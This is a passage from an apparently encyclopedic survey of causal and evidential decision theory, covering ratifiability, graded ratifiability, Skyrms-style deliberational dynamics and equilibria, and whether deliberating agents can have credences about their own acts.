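We can assume for simplicity that Dionysos is infallible. If the man goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth −1 to him and Damascus is worth 0, so Aleppo fails. Damascus fails in the same way. If he goes to Homs, Homs is worth −20 and the other cities are worth −25, so Homs passes. Homs would pass even if Dionysos were much less reliable. If he were equally likely to mistakenly predict Aleppo or Damascus for a man who goes to Homs, he would need to be right only about two times in three.

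Most people would say the man should put up with the orgy. Homs looks best to him only if he is already about two-thirds confident that Dionysos predicted he would go there. If he thinks the three predictions equally likely, Homs is worth −13.3 and each of the other cities −8.7.

Skyrms published the original of such cases, a shell game, in 1984. Gallow's version offers an agent one of three shells, which a perfect predictor has filled with these sums in dollars:

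| | Predicted F | Predicted G | Predicted H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take G | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Take H | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Only F is ratifiable. G and H both fail because an agent who takes either one would have got a dollar more from the other, even though the agent leaves with $9. Schwarz gets the same result by adding a third option to the problem of the black and white boxes. The agent can leave both boxes closed and receive one cent, and if the predictor foresaw this, both boxes are empty. Leaving them closed is the only ratifiable option, even though an agent who opens either box is sure to get at least a dollar.

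Egan's objection to ratificationism uses a similar case from Anil Gupta. Because of how certain lesions are distributed, people who smoke cigars would tend to do better with cigarettes, and people who smoke cigarettes would tend to do better with cigars, but both groups would do worse if they gave up smoking. Non-smokers do best by not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option. Egan thinks it is absurd to recommend not smoking to someone who is deciding between cigars and cigarettes, and concludes that the case refutes every form of ratificationism.

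This case is less clear than the shell game because it compares the options separately for each kind of person, and leaves open whether non-smokers are better or worse off than smokers overall. If non-smokers are the healthiest of all, the recommendation not to smoke is hardly absurd. The intuition also assumes that the agent is already sure she is some kind of smoker. A mere leaning towards cigars can't make her sure, because she could notice it, infer that cigarettes would suit her better, and smoke those. Only her final decision can provide the evidence, and until she makes it she may still be a person who does best by not smoking. The shell game avoids the first difficulty, since its payoffs show how much an agent gives up by taking F.

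In 2011, Johan Gustafsson defended ratificationism against Egan with a new version intended to give the right recommendation in both the smoking cases and the button case. Repairs of this kind can easily turn ratificationism back into evidential decision theory. For example, a rule could keep an unratifiable option if its evidential value is at least as high as that of every ratifiable option, and then choose the remaining option with the highest evidential value. This gives $9 in the shell game. But the rule never excludes the option with the highest evidential value, so it always agrees with evidential decision theory, and Mary ends up taking one box.

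Schwarz himself suggests testing coarser options as well. "Aleppo or Damascus", treated as a single option, is ratifiable because if the man goes to one of the two and is equally likely to choose either, each is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10. He would find all the ratifiable options, from single acts to the combination of all acts, pick the best, and then consider only the acts it contains. If no state of indecision between those acts is stable, he may do any of them. Schwarz vaguely remembers that Sobel once proposed something similar.

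The suggestion gives the intuitive answer about Homs, but its results depend heavily on how the agent measures which combination is best. In Newcomb's problem, "one box or both" is trivially ratifiable because it leaves no alternative. If Mary is equally likely to do either, taking box A alone is worth 5 to her and taking both is worth 6, so the combination is worth 5.5. If she supposes that she takes both boxes, doing so is worth only 2. So if she ranks each combination by its value supposing she chooses it, she should pick "one box or both". She may then take one box, which is the result that causal theorists wanted to avoid. Also, no indecision between the two acts is stable, because taking both is always better by 1.

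Schwarz also sets out a case for going to Homs, though he doesn't quite endorse it. The man can defend this choice much as Mary defends taking both boxes. He admits going to Aleppo would be better news, but says he isn't trying to give himself good news. Dionysos knows the man is rational and has already prepared the gas, so the man's choice is between torture in Homs and death elsewhere. He wishes Dionysos had thought him irrational, because he would then have had better options.

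People who reason like this end up with −20, and people who go to Aleppo end up with −1. But average winnings are weak evidence against a theory, as Arntzenius's baseball bets showed. Weatherson (2024) supports the same conclusion in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* with a series of choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse than causal theorists. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute causal decision theory, then Egan's cases of the smoking lesion and the psychopath button don't either. A causal theorist who accepts bad news from Mary's choice can't reject a decision merely because it is bad news.

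But the parallel with Mary is imperfect. Taking both boxes is better for her whether box A is full or empty, while going to Homs is better only if Dionysos predicted it. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, Homs is worse than either by at least 9. A man on his way to Aleppo could defend his choice in much the same way as the man on his way to Homs. He could say that Homs would be far worse, given what Dionysos has almost certainly predicted, and that he is right to avoid it. The only flaw in this defence is that Damascus would be better than Aleppo by 1.

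### Degrees of ratifiability

That single unit disqualifies Aleppo under a pass-or-fail test. David James Barnett, in work on what he calls graded ratifiability, and Gallow both take account of how far each option falls short. For a choice between two acts they use the same rule, which in Skyrms's notation is

N(A,B) = [U(A|A) − U(B|A)] − [U(B|B) − U(A|B)]

The first bracket is A's lead over B on the supposition that the agent does A. The second is B's lead over A on the supposition that she does B. Either lead can be negative. If N(A,B) is positive, she has reason to prefer A, and if it is negative, she has reason to prefer B. Her act credences play no part. Applied to the cases above, the rule gives these results:

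| Choice of A or B | A's lead, supposing A | B's lead, supposing B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes or one (Mary) | 1 | −1 | Both boxes, by 2 |
| Not pushing or pushing (Johnny) | −10 | −89 | Not pushing, by 79 |
| White box or black | −999 | −999,998 | White, by 998,999 |
| Act 2 or Act 1 (Nice Demon) | 2 | 1 | Act 2, by 1 |
| Act 1 or Act 2 (demon with gift) | 3 | 1 | Act 1, by 2 |
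| Shell G or shell F | 8 | 1 | G, by 7 |

The rule gives the causal theorist's verdict about Mary and Egan's verdict about Johnny. The demon's gift doesn't affect its verdict, because the 5 units appear in the value of both acts and cancel. Gallow describes the idea as managing the right kind of news. An act can be evidence about how good the world is in ways the agent can't influence, and he thinks she should disregard that. It can also be evidence about how much good the act itself would do compared with the alternative. In his view, evidential theorists go wrong only by lumping the two together. In the case of the coloured boxes, someone who follows Gallow opens the white box and gets $1, while an evidential theorist opens the black one and gets $2.

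Gallow's case of the Frustrator shows how grading helps when every option fails. Box C always contains $40. The contents of A and B depend on a predictor who is 80% reliable and whose errors are split evenly between the other two boxes. If she expected the agent to choose A, she put $100 in B and nothing in A. If she expected B, she put $100 in A and nothing in B. If she expected C, she put $40 in each of A and B. If the agent takes A, the expected values are $14 for A, $84 for B and $40 for C. If the agent takes C, A and B are worth $42 each. All three boxes are unratifiable, but C falls short of the best alternative by only $2, while A and B each fall short by $70. On Gallow's rule, the agent should prefer C to each of the others by 24.

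If she maximises present utility, she will never choose C, because at least one of A and B is worth more than $40 whatever her act credences are. Yet if she had to choose between only A and C, and thought herself equally likely to take either, A would be worth $28 and she would take C. The same holds for B and C. On Gallow's theory, an option that wins every pairwise comparison is the best choice from the whole menu.

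Some menus have no such winner. Suppose a predictor who is 80% reliable, with errors again evenly divided, puts $50 in box R if he expects the agent to choose P, $100 in Q if he expects her to choose R, and $150 in P if he expects her to choose Q, and leaves the other boxes empty. Then N(P,Q) is 115, N(Q,R) is 80 and N(R,P) is 15, so the agent has reason to prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. According to Gallow, Barnett accepts that her preferences will be cyclic, but Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational. In his procedure, the agent lists her reasons from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a cycle with the stronger ones above it. This removes the preference for R over P, so she chooses P. Gallow adapted the procedure from a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman. When some reasons are equally strong, an option is permissible if it comes out on top under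 some acceptable way of breaking the ties.

No options need to be struck out in Dionysos in Damascus. If the man goes to Aleppo, Aleppo beats Homs by −1 − (−10) = 9. If he goes to Homs, Homs beats Aleppo by −20 − (−25) = 5. So N(Aleppo, Homs) is 9 − 5 = 4, and the figures are the same for Damascus against Homs. Aleppo and Damascus tie, since each falls short of the other by 1. The man should therefore go to either Aleppo or Damascus, as most people would expect.

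In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow changes the two values of −25 to −30, which makes the gas slightly worse. On the supposition that the man goes to Homs, Homs now beats Aleppo by 10, while Aleppo's lead is still 9. N(Aleppo, Homs) therefore falls to −1, and Gallow says the man should go to Homs. Choosing Homs is terrible news about the world, but it is the best news available about how much good his choice is doing.

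The changed verdict is hard to accept. If Dionysos is infallible, no traveller ever breathes the gas, because it is in Aleppo and Damascus only when the man is in Homs. Making the gas 5 units worse therefore changes nothing that will happen to him, whichever city he chooses. Yet it moves Gallow's recommendation from a city where the man expects −1 to a city where he expects −20. A causal theorist will reply that the value of what he avoids by going to Homs is what matters. But someone who rejected Homs as too unpleasant in the first version is unlikely to find it acceptable in the second.

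In rare cases, the theory also conflicts with the principle that an act is the better choice if it is better in every state. Gallow discusses an example from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells in which an agent points at a black or a white box to receive its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box she didn't expect the agent to point at. The predictor is always right if the agent uses her left hand, but right only half the time if the agent uses her right hand, which also costs a small fee, say $1. Wherever the money is, pointing at a given box with the left hand is $1 better than pointing at it with the right. But an agent who uses her left hand is sure to get nothing, while one who uses her right can expect $49. Gallow's theory favours the right hand. The agent has a reason of strength 98 to prefer pointing at black with her right hand to pointing at white with her left, and a reason of strength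 only 2 to prefer her left hand to her right when pointing at black. The weaker reasons help to form a cycle, and the stronger ones override them. When there are only two options, the theory always favours a dominant act, so Mary can still rely on the principle.

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that it is always rational for an agent to choose an option she knows is her best. In the Nice Demon, for example, an agent who is certain that she will do Act 1 knows that it pays 1 and that Act 2 would pay nothing, but Gallow's theory counts Act 1 as the wrong choice. The same conflict arises in the shell game. An agent who is certain that she will take F knows that the other shells are empty, so if the platitude is true, she may take her dollar.

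Under the platitude, she may take F once she is certain that she will, but she doesn't have to become certain, as she would under a rule that admits only ratifiable options. If she goes by causal expected utility, she should take F when she is more than about 90% confident that the predictor expected it, and G or H otherwise. What she ought to do then depends on how confident she is that she will take F, and on how that confidence should change while she deliberates.

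## How deliberation revises the agent's prediction of her act

Skyrms has a model of how that confidence should change, which he set out most fully in a 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. The agent in the model has an *act credence* for each option, which is her degree of belief that she will end up doing it. (Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such credences.)

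*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes deliberation in this model as a feedback loop. If acts and states are correlated, as they are for Mary and her two boxes, the agent's confidence that she will do a certain act is evidence about the state. That evidence changes the expected utilities of her options, and if she expects to follow her decision theory, those utilities are evidence about what she will do. She can gain information each time round the loop without observing anything outside her own thinking.

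### The model step by step

The agent begins with credences in her acts and in the dependency hypotheses. She then does the following:

1. She works out the causal expected utility of each act, U(A), from her present credences in the hypotheses.
2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by her credence that she will do the act. The result is the *status quo value*, SQ = Σ P(A) U(A), which is what she expects to get while she is still undecided.
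3. She raises her credence in acts that are worth more than SQ, at the expense of the others.
4. She revises her credence in each hypothesis to match her new act credences: P(K) = Σ P(K|A) P(A).
5. She goes back to step 1, and stops when her credences no longer change.

Skyrms says that a rule for step 3 *seeks the good* if it raises the agent's credence only in acts that are better than the status quo, and raises her total credence in those acts. Under any such rule, she stops revising her credences exactly when no act is worth more than SQ. Since SQ is an average, every act in which she still has some credence must then be worth the same, and no other act can be worth more. Credences that meet this condition are a *deliberational equilibrium*. If she is certain of a single act in equilibrium, that act is ratifiable.

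Step 4 holds P(K|A) fixed, which Jeffrey took as the mark of treating an act as a cause. Arntzenius considers this the natural way to revise, but his theory requires only that the agent have some definite way of adjusting her other credences without changing her new act credences.

### Two update rules

Step 3 also leaves open how much the agent's credences should change. Under *Bayesian dynamics*, she multiplies her credence in each act by the ratio of its utility to the status quo value:

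P′(A) = P(A) × U(A)/SQ

Here P′ is her new credence. If an act is worth 10% more than the status quo, her credence in it goes up by 10%. The rule resembles Bayes' theorem, which also multiplies an old credence by a ratio. To prevent negative credences, she has to measure utility on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0.

*Nash dynamics* uses differences between utilities. Let C(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds SQ, or 0 if it doesn't exceed it. Then

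P′(A) = [k P(A) + C(A)] / [k + Σ C(B)]

where the sum runs over all the acts B. The constant k sets the speed of deliberation, with a larger k giving smaller steps. The mathematician John Nash used this formula, with k = 1, in his 1951 proof that every finite game has an equilibrium.

The two rules differ when the agent is already certain of what she will do. Bayesian dynamics revises her credences only by multiplying them, so an act with credence 0 stays at 0. If Johnny became certain that he would push the button, he would remain certain under this rule, even though pushing would then be worth −89 and not pushing 0. Under Nash dynamics, he would start to doubt that he would push. Strictly speaking, then, Bayesian dynamics seeks the good only among acts in which the agent has some credence.

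Each rule also depends on an arbitrary feature of the utility scale. Adding the same positive constant to every utility makes the Bayesian steps smaller, and doubling every utility has the same effect under Nash dynamics as halving k. These changes don't normally affect her preferences, and they don't move the equilibria. But they affect how fast her probabilities change and, as the case of the man in Damascus will show, whether they settle.

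### Murder Lesion

Joyce gives a second version of Egan's Murder Lesion, with a worse penalty for missing. Shooting the king is worth −30 if you have the lesion and 10 if you don't, and refraining is worth 0. Your credence that you have the lesion is 0.2. You think you would be 80% likely to shoot with the lesion and 10% likely without it, so your credence that you will shoot is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. By Bayes' theorem, your credence that you have the lesion is 0.16/0.24 = 2/3 given that you shoot, and 0.04/0.76 = 1/19 given that you refrain.

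If L is the hypothesis that you have the lesion, then U(shoot) = 10 − 40P(L). Shooting is worth 2 at the start, and the status quo value is 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. The difference is 1.52, so Nash dynamics with k = 20 gives a new credence in shooting of

(20 × 0.24 + 1.52)/(20 + 1.52) = 0.294

Being more confident that you will shoot, you become more confident that you have the lesion, and shooting looks less attractive. The process continues like this:

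| Revisions so far | Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.233 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.243 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.12 |
| Limit | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

The limit doesn't depend on k, as long as the steps are small enough for your credence to converge. Shooting and refraining are equally good when P(L) = 1/4. If s is your credence that you will shoot, P(L) is (2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s), which equals 1/4 when s = 9/28, or about 0.321.

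Bayesian dynamics leads to the same result more slowly. Adding 30 to every utility makes the worst outcome 0, so at the start shooting is worth 32, refraining 30 and the status quo 30.48. Your credence that you will shoot rises from 0.24 to 0.24 × 32/30.48 = 0.252, and then to 0.263.

These calculations hold fixed your credence in the lesion given each act. You could instead hold fixed your credence in each act given the lesion or its absence. The equilibrium credence in the lesion would still be 1/4, but your credence in shooting would then be 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.275. This method also has an odd consequence. Your credence in shooting could never leave the range from 0.1 to 0.8, so even if you knew that shooting was better with or without the lesion, you would have to think yourself at least 20% likely to refrain. Joyce considers this incompatible with seeing yourself as fully free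 to shoot. Jeffrey's smoker was in the same position, because once she knew her genes, her credence in continuing could only be 0.9 or 0.5.

### Johnny's equilibrium

Johnny's button works in the same way. If q is his credence that he is a psychopath, pushing is worth 10 − 110q and not pushing is worth 0, so the two acts are equally good when q = 1/11. He is certain that he isn't a psychopath if he doesn't push, and 90% confident that he is one if he does. So q is 0.9 times his credence that he will push. In equilibrium, that credence is (1/11)/0.9 = 10/99, or about 0.10.

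Arntzenius gives different figures, 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but they do not fit his payoffs. If q were 9/110, pushing would be worth 10 − 9 = 1, which is better than not pushing, so Johnny should become more confident that he will push. The two figures are consistent with each other, since 9/110 is 0.9 × 10/110. Arntzenius seems to have given pushing the credence of 1/11 that being a psychopath should have.

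Johnny starts with a credence of only 1/90 in pushing, and pushing looks very attractive, so his credence can easily overshoot. Under Nash dynamics with k = 20, it jumps from 0.01 to 0.31, falls to 0.24 and then 0.20, and continues more and more slowly towards 0.10.

### Settling and failing to settle

In the Damascus case, the size of the steps can determine whether deliberation settles. Suppose that Death's appointment book is right 90% of the time and that the man begins 30% confident that he will go to Aleppo. Under Nash dynamics with k = 1, his credence rises from 0.30 to 0.43, 0.46 and 0.48, and approaches 0.5, where the two cities are equally good. With the larger steps given by k = 0.1, it goes from 0.30 to 0.78, 0.17, 0.85 and 0.15, and then keeps swinging between about 0.15 and 0.85. With k = 0, he becomes certain of whichever city looks better and then changes his mind completely,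 as in the usual description of the case.

According to Armendt, rules that seek the good and change the man's credences continuously are guaranteed to bring him to equilibrium without this swinging. Rules that work in discrete steps may swing, but they also converge if they have suitable properties, such as responding less strongly as deliberation goes on. So the endless reversals in Death in Damascus come from how strongly the man reacts to his own inclinations, and more time to think would not stop them if he kept reacting so strongly.

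### Arntzenius's theory and the existence of equilibria

Arntzenius turns Skyrms's model into a requirement of rationality. In his *deliberational decision theory*, a person is rational if her credences are in equilibrium at the end of her deliberation. The theory therefore assesses her credences in her acts, not the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. In *deliberational causal decision theory*, the version he defends, her update rule must seek the good as measured by causal expected utility. In an evidential version, she raises her credence in acts of above-average evidential value. Mary would then become certain that she will take only box A, so gradual deliberation doesn't by itself decide Newcomb's problem.

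A requirement to be in equilibrium would be of little use if some problems had no equilibrium. Every problem with two acts, A and B, has one as long as P(K|A) and P(K|B) stay fixed. Let *a* be the agent's credence that she will do A. Her credence in each hypothesis K is then *a*P(K|A) + (1 − *a*)P(K|B), so the graph of U(A) − U(B) against *a* is a straight line. If A is at least as good as B when *a* is 1, then A is ratifiable and certainty of A is an equilibrium. If B is at least as good as A when *a* is 0, the same is true of B. Otherwise, neither act is ratifiable. A is then worse than B when she is certain of A and better when she is certain of B, so the line crosses zero at some *a* between 0 and 1. At that point the acts are equally good and she has no reason to revise her credence, so she is in equilibrium while undecided.

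Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that any continuous update rule has an equilibrium, for any finite number of acts and states. A rule is continuous if a tiny difference in old credences never causes a sudden jump in new ones. With three acts, the possible act credences form a triangle, where each corner represents certainty of one act. The update rule moves every point to some point of the triangle. If the rule is continuous, then by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is an equilibrium. The same argument works in more dimensions, because the set of possible credences is always closed and bounded, and contains the straight line between any two of its points.

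Bayesian dynamics leaves every corner of the triangle fixed, even those that stand for bad choices, so the theorem would prove very little about it. The theorem is informative for a rule such as Nash dynamics, which moves the agent away from certainty about an act whenever another act is better.

The continuity assumption excludes certain predictors. Suppose a predictor puts a dollar in box B if the agent's final credence that she will take box A is at least one half, and puts it in A otherwise. Whenever her credence in taking A is below one half, A is the better box and her credence should go up. Once it reaches one half, B is better and her credence should go down, so no credence is in equilibrium. Arntzenius replies that the laws of physics are probably continuous, and that no system obeying continuous laws could respond so abruptly to a person's credences.

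This reply concerns which predictors can exist, but an equilibrium depends on what the agent believes, and she might be wrong about physics and believe that she faces such a predictor. The exception is still narrow, because there is an equilibrium if she allows for even slight imprecision in how the predictor reads her credences. The chance of finding the dollar in B then rises steeply but continuously from 0 to 1, and the equilibrium is where that chance is one half.

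### Choosing among equilibria

Some problems have several equilibria. Gallow's case of the fairy godmother and her cake has three:

| Credence in Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |

The middle equilibrium, where the agent's credence in going to Aleppo is 0.8, is unstable. If his credence is slightly higher, Aleppo is better and his credence keeps rising; if it is slightly lower, it keeps falling. In Skyrms's model, an agent who starts at 0.85 becomes certain that he will go to Aleppo, while one who starts at 0.75 becomes certain that he will go to Damascus, even if both have the same utilities and the same opinion of the godmother.

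Arntzenius doesn't want an ideally rational person to depend on her starting point. He also finds it awkward for her to have any starting point, since her credences before reaching equilibrium would be wrong, and an ideally rational person should never have wrong credences. He concludes that she is *always* in equilibrium, and that the step-by-step model is only a "crutch" for seeing that equilibria exist. He accepts that there must be facts about which update rule she ought to use, even if she never uses one, because otherwise it would be undefined whether she is in equilibrium. This assumption is fairly modest, since under every rule that seeks the good, she is in equilibrium when no act beats the status quo.

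He then adds that an ideally rational person is in an equilibrium with at least as much utility as any other. For the godmother's guest, this is certainty of Damascus, worth 9. The requirement also matters in the shell game, which has three equilibria. One is certainty of F, the only ratifiable act, which pays $1. Another is a credence of one half in each of G and H, which makes them worth $9.50 each, while F is worth $1. The third is a credence of 17/19 in F and 1/19 in each of the others, which makes all three shells worth $1. Arntzenius's ideal agent is therefore in the second equilibrium, undecided between G and H. An agent who deliberates in Skyrms's way and starts out equally confident of G and H reaches that equilibrium only if her initial credence in each is above 1/19. If it is below 1/19, she becomes certain of F.

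Dionysos in Damascus gives similar results. If Dionysos is infallible, being certain of going to Homs is an equilibrium worth −20, and being evenly undecided between Aleppo and Damascus is another, worth −0.5. The extra condition selects the second, although going to Homs is the only ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, Mary still takes both boxes under this condition, because taking both is always better by 1 and being certain of taking both is her only equilibrium.

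However, a causal theorist may object to how the condition compares equilibria. The utility of an equilibrium in which the agent is certain of an act equals that act's evidential value, so the condition goes wrong in the case of the demon with a gift, just as evidential value did. It selects Act 2 because of the 5 units that the act does not cause. Arntzenius could say that his condition evaluates states of mind, not acts, but he would then have to justify it by something other than the causal rule.

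### Whether the agent must reach equilibrium

Armendt rejects the equilibrium requirement. He thinks causal decision theory already gives the right advice at every moment, relative to the agent's credences at that moment. In Joyce's second version of Murder Lesion, you should shoot if you stop deliberating when your credence in the lesion is 0.2. But if you become certain that you will shoot, your credence in the lesion rises to 2/3 and shooting is worth about −16.7, so you should refrain if you stop then. On Armendt's view, Egan found an error only because he used the theory's first recommendation to judge an act performed after the agent's credences had changed.

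Joyce, by contrast, argues for going on to equilibrium. He holds that before an agent acts, she should use all the relevant information she can get without giving anything up. If she gives up nothing by deliberating, and deliberation keeps producing such information, she isn't in a position to choose until the information runs out. Armendt agrees that this is good advice, but points out that an agent who deliberates does give something up, if only the chance to do something else. Finding the equilibrium can also be very hard in a problem with many acts and awkward numbers. When more thought would mean giving up too much, he says, acting on one's present credences can be perfectly rational. Huttegger accepts that real deliberation always means giving something up, but defends the idealisation for his own purpose of comparing the best versions of the causal and evidential theories.

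Skyrms doesn't make equilibrium a condition of rational action. In a passage that Armendt quotes, he considers an agent who has to act before she has settled. He argues that, without special knowledge, she has no reason to think her response will be worse than it would otherwise have been. Her current expected utilities may change, but they are in a sense her best estimate of what they will be when she has to act. This defence fits an agent who can't tell which way her evaluations are moving. It fits Johnny less well when he has just noticed how attractive pushing looks, because he can foresee that deciding to push would make it look terrible.

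### When deliberation leads to a Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only her own. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that it assigns a probability to each act. To connect deliberation with games, Arntzenius has each player treat the other players' acts as states of the world.

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose *a* or *b* without communicating. They get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. If x is Ann's credence that Bob will choose *a*, then *a* is worth 2x to her and *b* is worth 1 − x, so *a* is better when x is above 1/3. Suppose they both begin with a credence of 0.5 that Ann will choose *a* and a credence of 0.5 that Bob will. Both then become certain that they will both choose *a*. If they both begin with credences of 0.2 instead,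 both become certain that they will both choose *b*. Either way they reach a Nash equilibrium. But if Ann's credences begin at 0.2 and Bob's at 0.5, Ann can become certain that they will both choose *b* while Bob becomes certain that they will both choose *a*. Each is then in a deliberational equilibrium, but they both get nothing because Ann chooses *b* and Bob chooses *a*.

Arntzenius takes from Skyrms conditions that prevent this. All the players begin with the same credences about everyone's acts, including their own, and they treat these acts as uncorrelated. Each player knows the others' update rules and uses them to revise her credences about what the others will do. The deliberational equilibria are then exactly the Nash equilibria. The starting credences and the update rules determine which equilibrium, if any, the players reach. Arntzenius acknowledges that these assumptions are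 strong and refers to Skyrms's book for ways to weaken them.

The players' acts are assumed to be uncorrelated, so this case lacks the correlation that causes trouble in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. Ann's inclination towards *a* is not in itself evidence about Bob. Her opinion of him changes because she works through his deliberation alongside her own. Arntzenius notes that, because the acts are uncorrelated, it makes no difference here whether the players follow the causal or the evidential version of his theory.

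Rabinowicz's example of the two travellers shows what can happen without that assumption. X going left and Y going right is a Nash equilibrium, since they would meet and neither would gain by changing roads. But going left isn't ratifiable for X, because he expects Y to make the same choice as him, so he can't end his deliberation certain that he will go left.

### Three or more acts

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but an agent who starts elsewhere may not move towards it. Armendt notes that, with more than two acts, the existence of a *stable* equilibrium under a given update rule is complicated and not always guaranteed.

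Suppose an agent plays rock, paper, scissors against a perfect predictor, who has already picked the sign he expects her to choose. A win is worth 1 to her, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Her only equilibrium is a credence of 1/3 in choosing each sign. If she starts elsewhere and follows a version of Bayesian dynamics in which her credences change continuously, they circle the equilibrium in a closed loop. As she leans towards rock, paper looks better; as she leans towards paper, scissors looks better; and then rock looks better again. Her credences would spiral inwards and settle if a win were worth slightly more than 1, and spiral outwards if it were worth slightly less. With the original payoffs, they also spiral outwards if she revises them in separate steps, however small.

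So whether she settles depends on tiny differences in the payoffs and on the choice between two versions of the same rule. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, a process is *structurally unstable* if arbitrarily small changes to it can alter its general pattern. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, apply this idea to deliberation. They argue that when deliberation is structurally unstable, the decision problem doesn't fully determine the general course of deliberation. They use this point, together with decision instability, to answer an argument against causal decision theory by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. An objection based on where a causal theorist's deliberation would lead is weak if a slight change to the case would make it lead somewhere else.

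Programs that learn by trial and error are subject to similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly favour the actions with the highest estimates. The rewards can depend on both the action and the program's *policy*, the probabilities with which it takes each action. Bell and colleagues proved that if the estimates become accurate and the program comes to take only the actions it rates highest, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one in which every action with positive probability has the highest expected reward given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes for a reward of 5, although a policy of always taking one box would earn 10. A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously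 with the policy, but a program may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a program that almost always takes its top-rated action can't settle on that. Programs that shift their probabilities more gradually did settle reliably in an asymmetrical version of the problem, provided that they reduced their experimentation slowly enough. Simulated programs of this kind did not settle in a game of rock, paper, scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times as large as the reward for winning, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never would.

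## Whether a deliberating agent can predict her own act

Skyrms's model of deliberation begins with the agent's credences about her own acts. In Murder Lesion you start 24% confident that you will shoot, and Johnny starts with a credence of 1/90 that he will push the button. Some philosophers deny that people have such credences while they are making up their minds. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to assign them, since the acts are under the agent's own control. Isaac Levi, who defended the denial at greatest length, summarized it in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

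Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the thesis. On the weak one, an agent doesn't give a credence of 0 or 1 to any option she is choosing among. On the strong one, she gives her options no credences at all. The strong thesis also affects her beliefs about other things. If an event E is more likely given that she does A than given that she doesn't, the probability calculus implies that

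P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

The man in Damascus was 66% confident that Death's book listed Damascus. He thought the book was 90% likely to list Damascus if he stayed and 10% likely if he left, so his credence that he would stay had to be (0.66 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7. So if he can't have a credence about whether he will stay, he can't have one about which city the book lists.

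The sceptics could mean that an agent cannot have credences about her own acts while deliberating, that such credences are irrational, or only that they are useless. Critics of Spohn and Levi usually take them to hold one of the first two views. But Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies to Rabinowicz that an agent could have such credences without incoherence. He says they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, and would cause trouble only if she also used them to value bets and options.

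### Bets on one's own act

Many decision theorists measure credences by bets. Suppose an agent is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Her *betting rate* for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this approach that is also her credence in rain. Her rate should be the same for larger and smaller bets.

Spohn argued that an agent has no betting rate for her own acts. Suppose A is worth 4 units less to her than B, and she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 15 if she does A. The net gain of 5 makes A the better act, so she should take the bet and do A. If the bet instead costs 4 and returns 6, the ratio of price to prize is still 2/3, but the net gain of 2 leaves A worse than B, so she should refuse. Her willingness to bet depends on the difference between prize and price, not their ratio.

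Rabinowicz objects that the agent should take the first bet only if she is certain that she will then do A, since otherwise she risks losing 10 units. Spohn can't assume this certainty without giving up the weak thesis. Rabinowicz therefore repairs the argument by requiring only that the agent think it likely that she would do A after betting on it. The offer of the bet then raises her credence in A by giving her a new reason to do A, so her response can't measure the credence she had before.

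The repaired argument may also rule out credences about future acts, which Levi allows, because a bet on what the agent will do next week would change her credence in that act in the same way. A sceptic could avoid this by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so that it gives her no motive next week. But if she chooses the act and the bet together, she has no time to forget. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent therefore has no betting rates for her present options. He concludes that an agent can have a credence without a corresponding betting rate.

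Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, supports this with an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. Offering him the bet is therefore a bad way to measure how confident he was beforehand, but he was still confident before the offer.

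Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal an agent's credence that she will do A. She agrees to trade a bet on A at a fixed price, with no idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it, so the agreement gives her no motive for or against A. Suppose her credence in A is 0.7 and the bet pays 10 if she does A. At a price of 7, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 6, buying has an expected value of 1, but selling has an expected value of −1. If she judges the agreement by the worse of the two expected values, she will accept it only at a price of 7, which is 0.7 of the payout. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this ignorant of which side they will be on. But the arrangement is coherent, so a credence in one's own act can have some connection with betting.

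### Whether an option must be uncertain to be open

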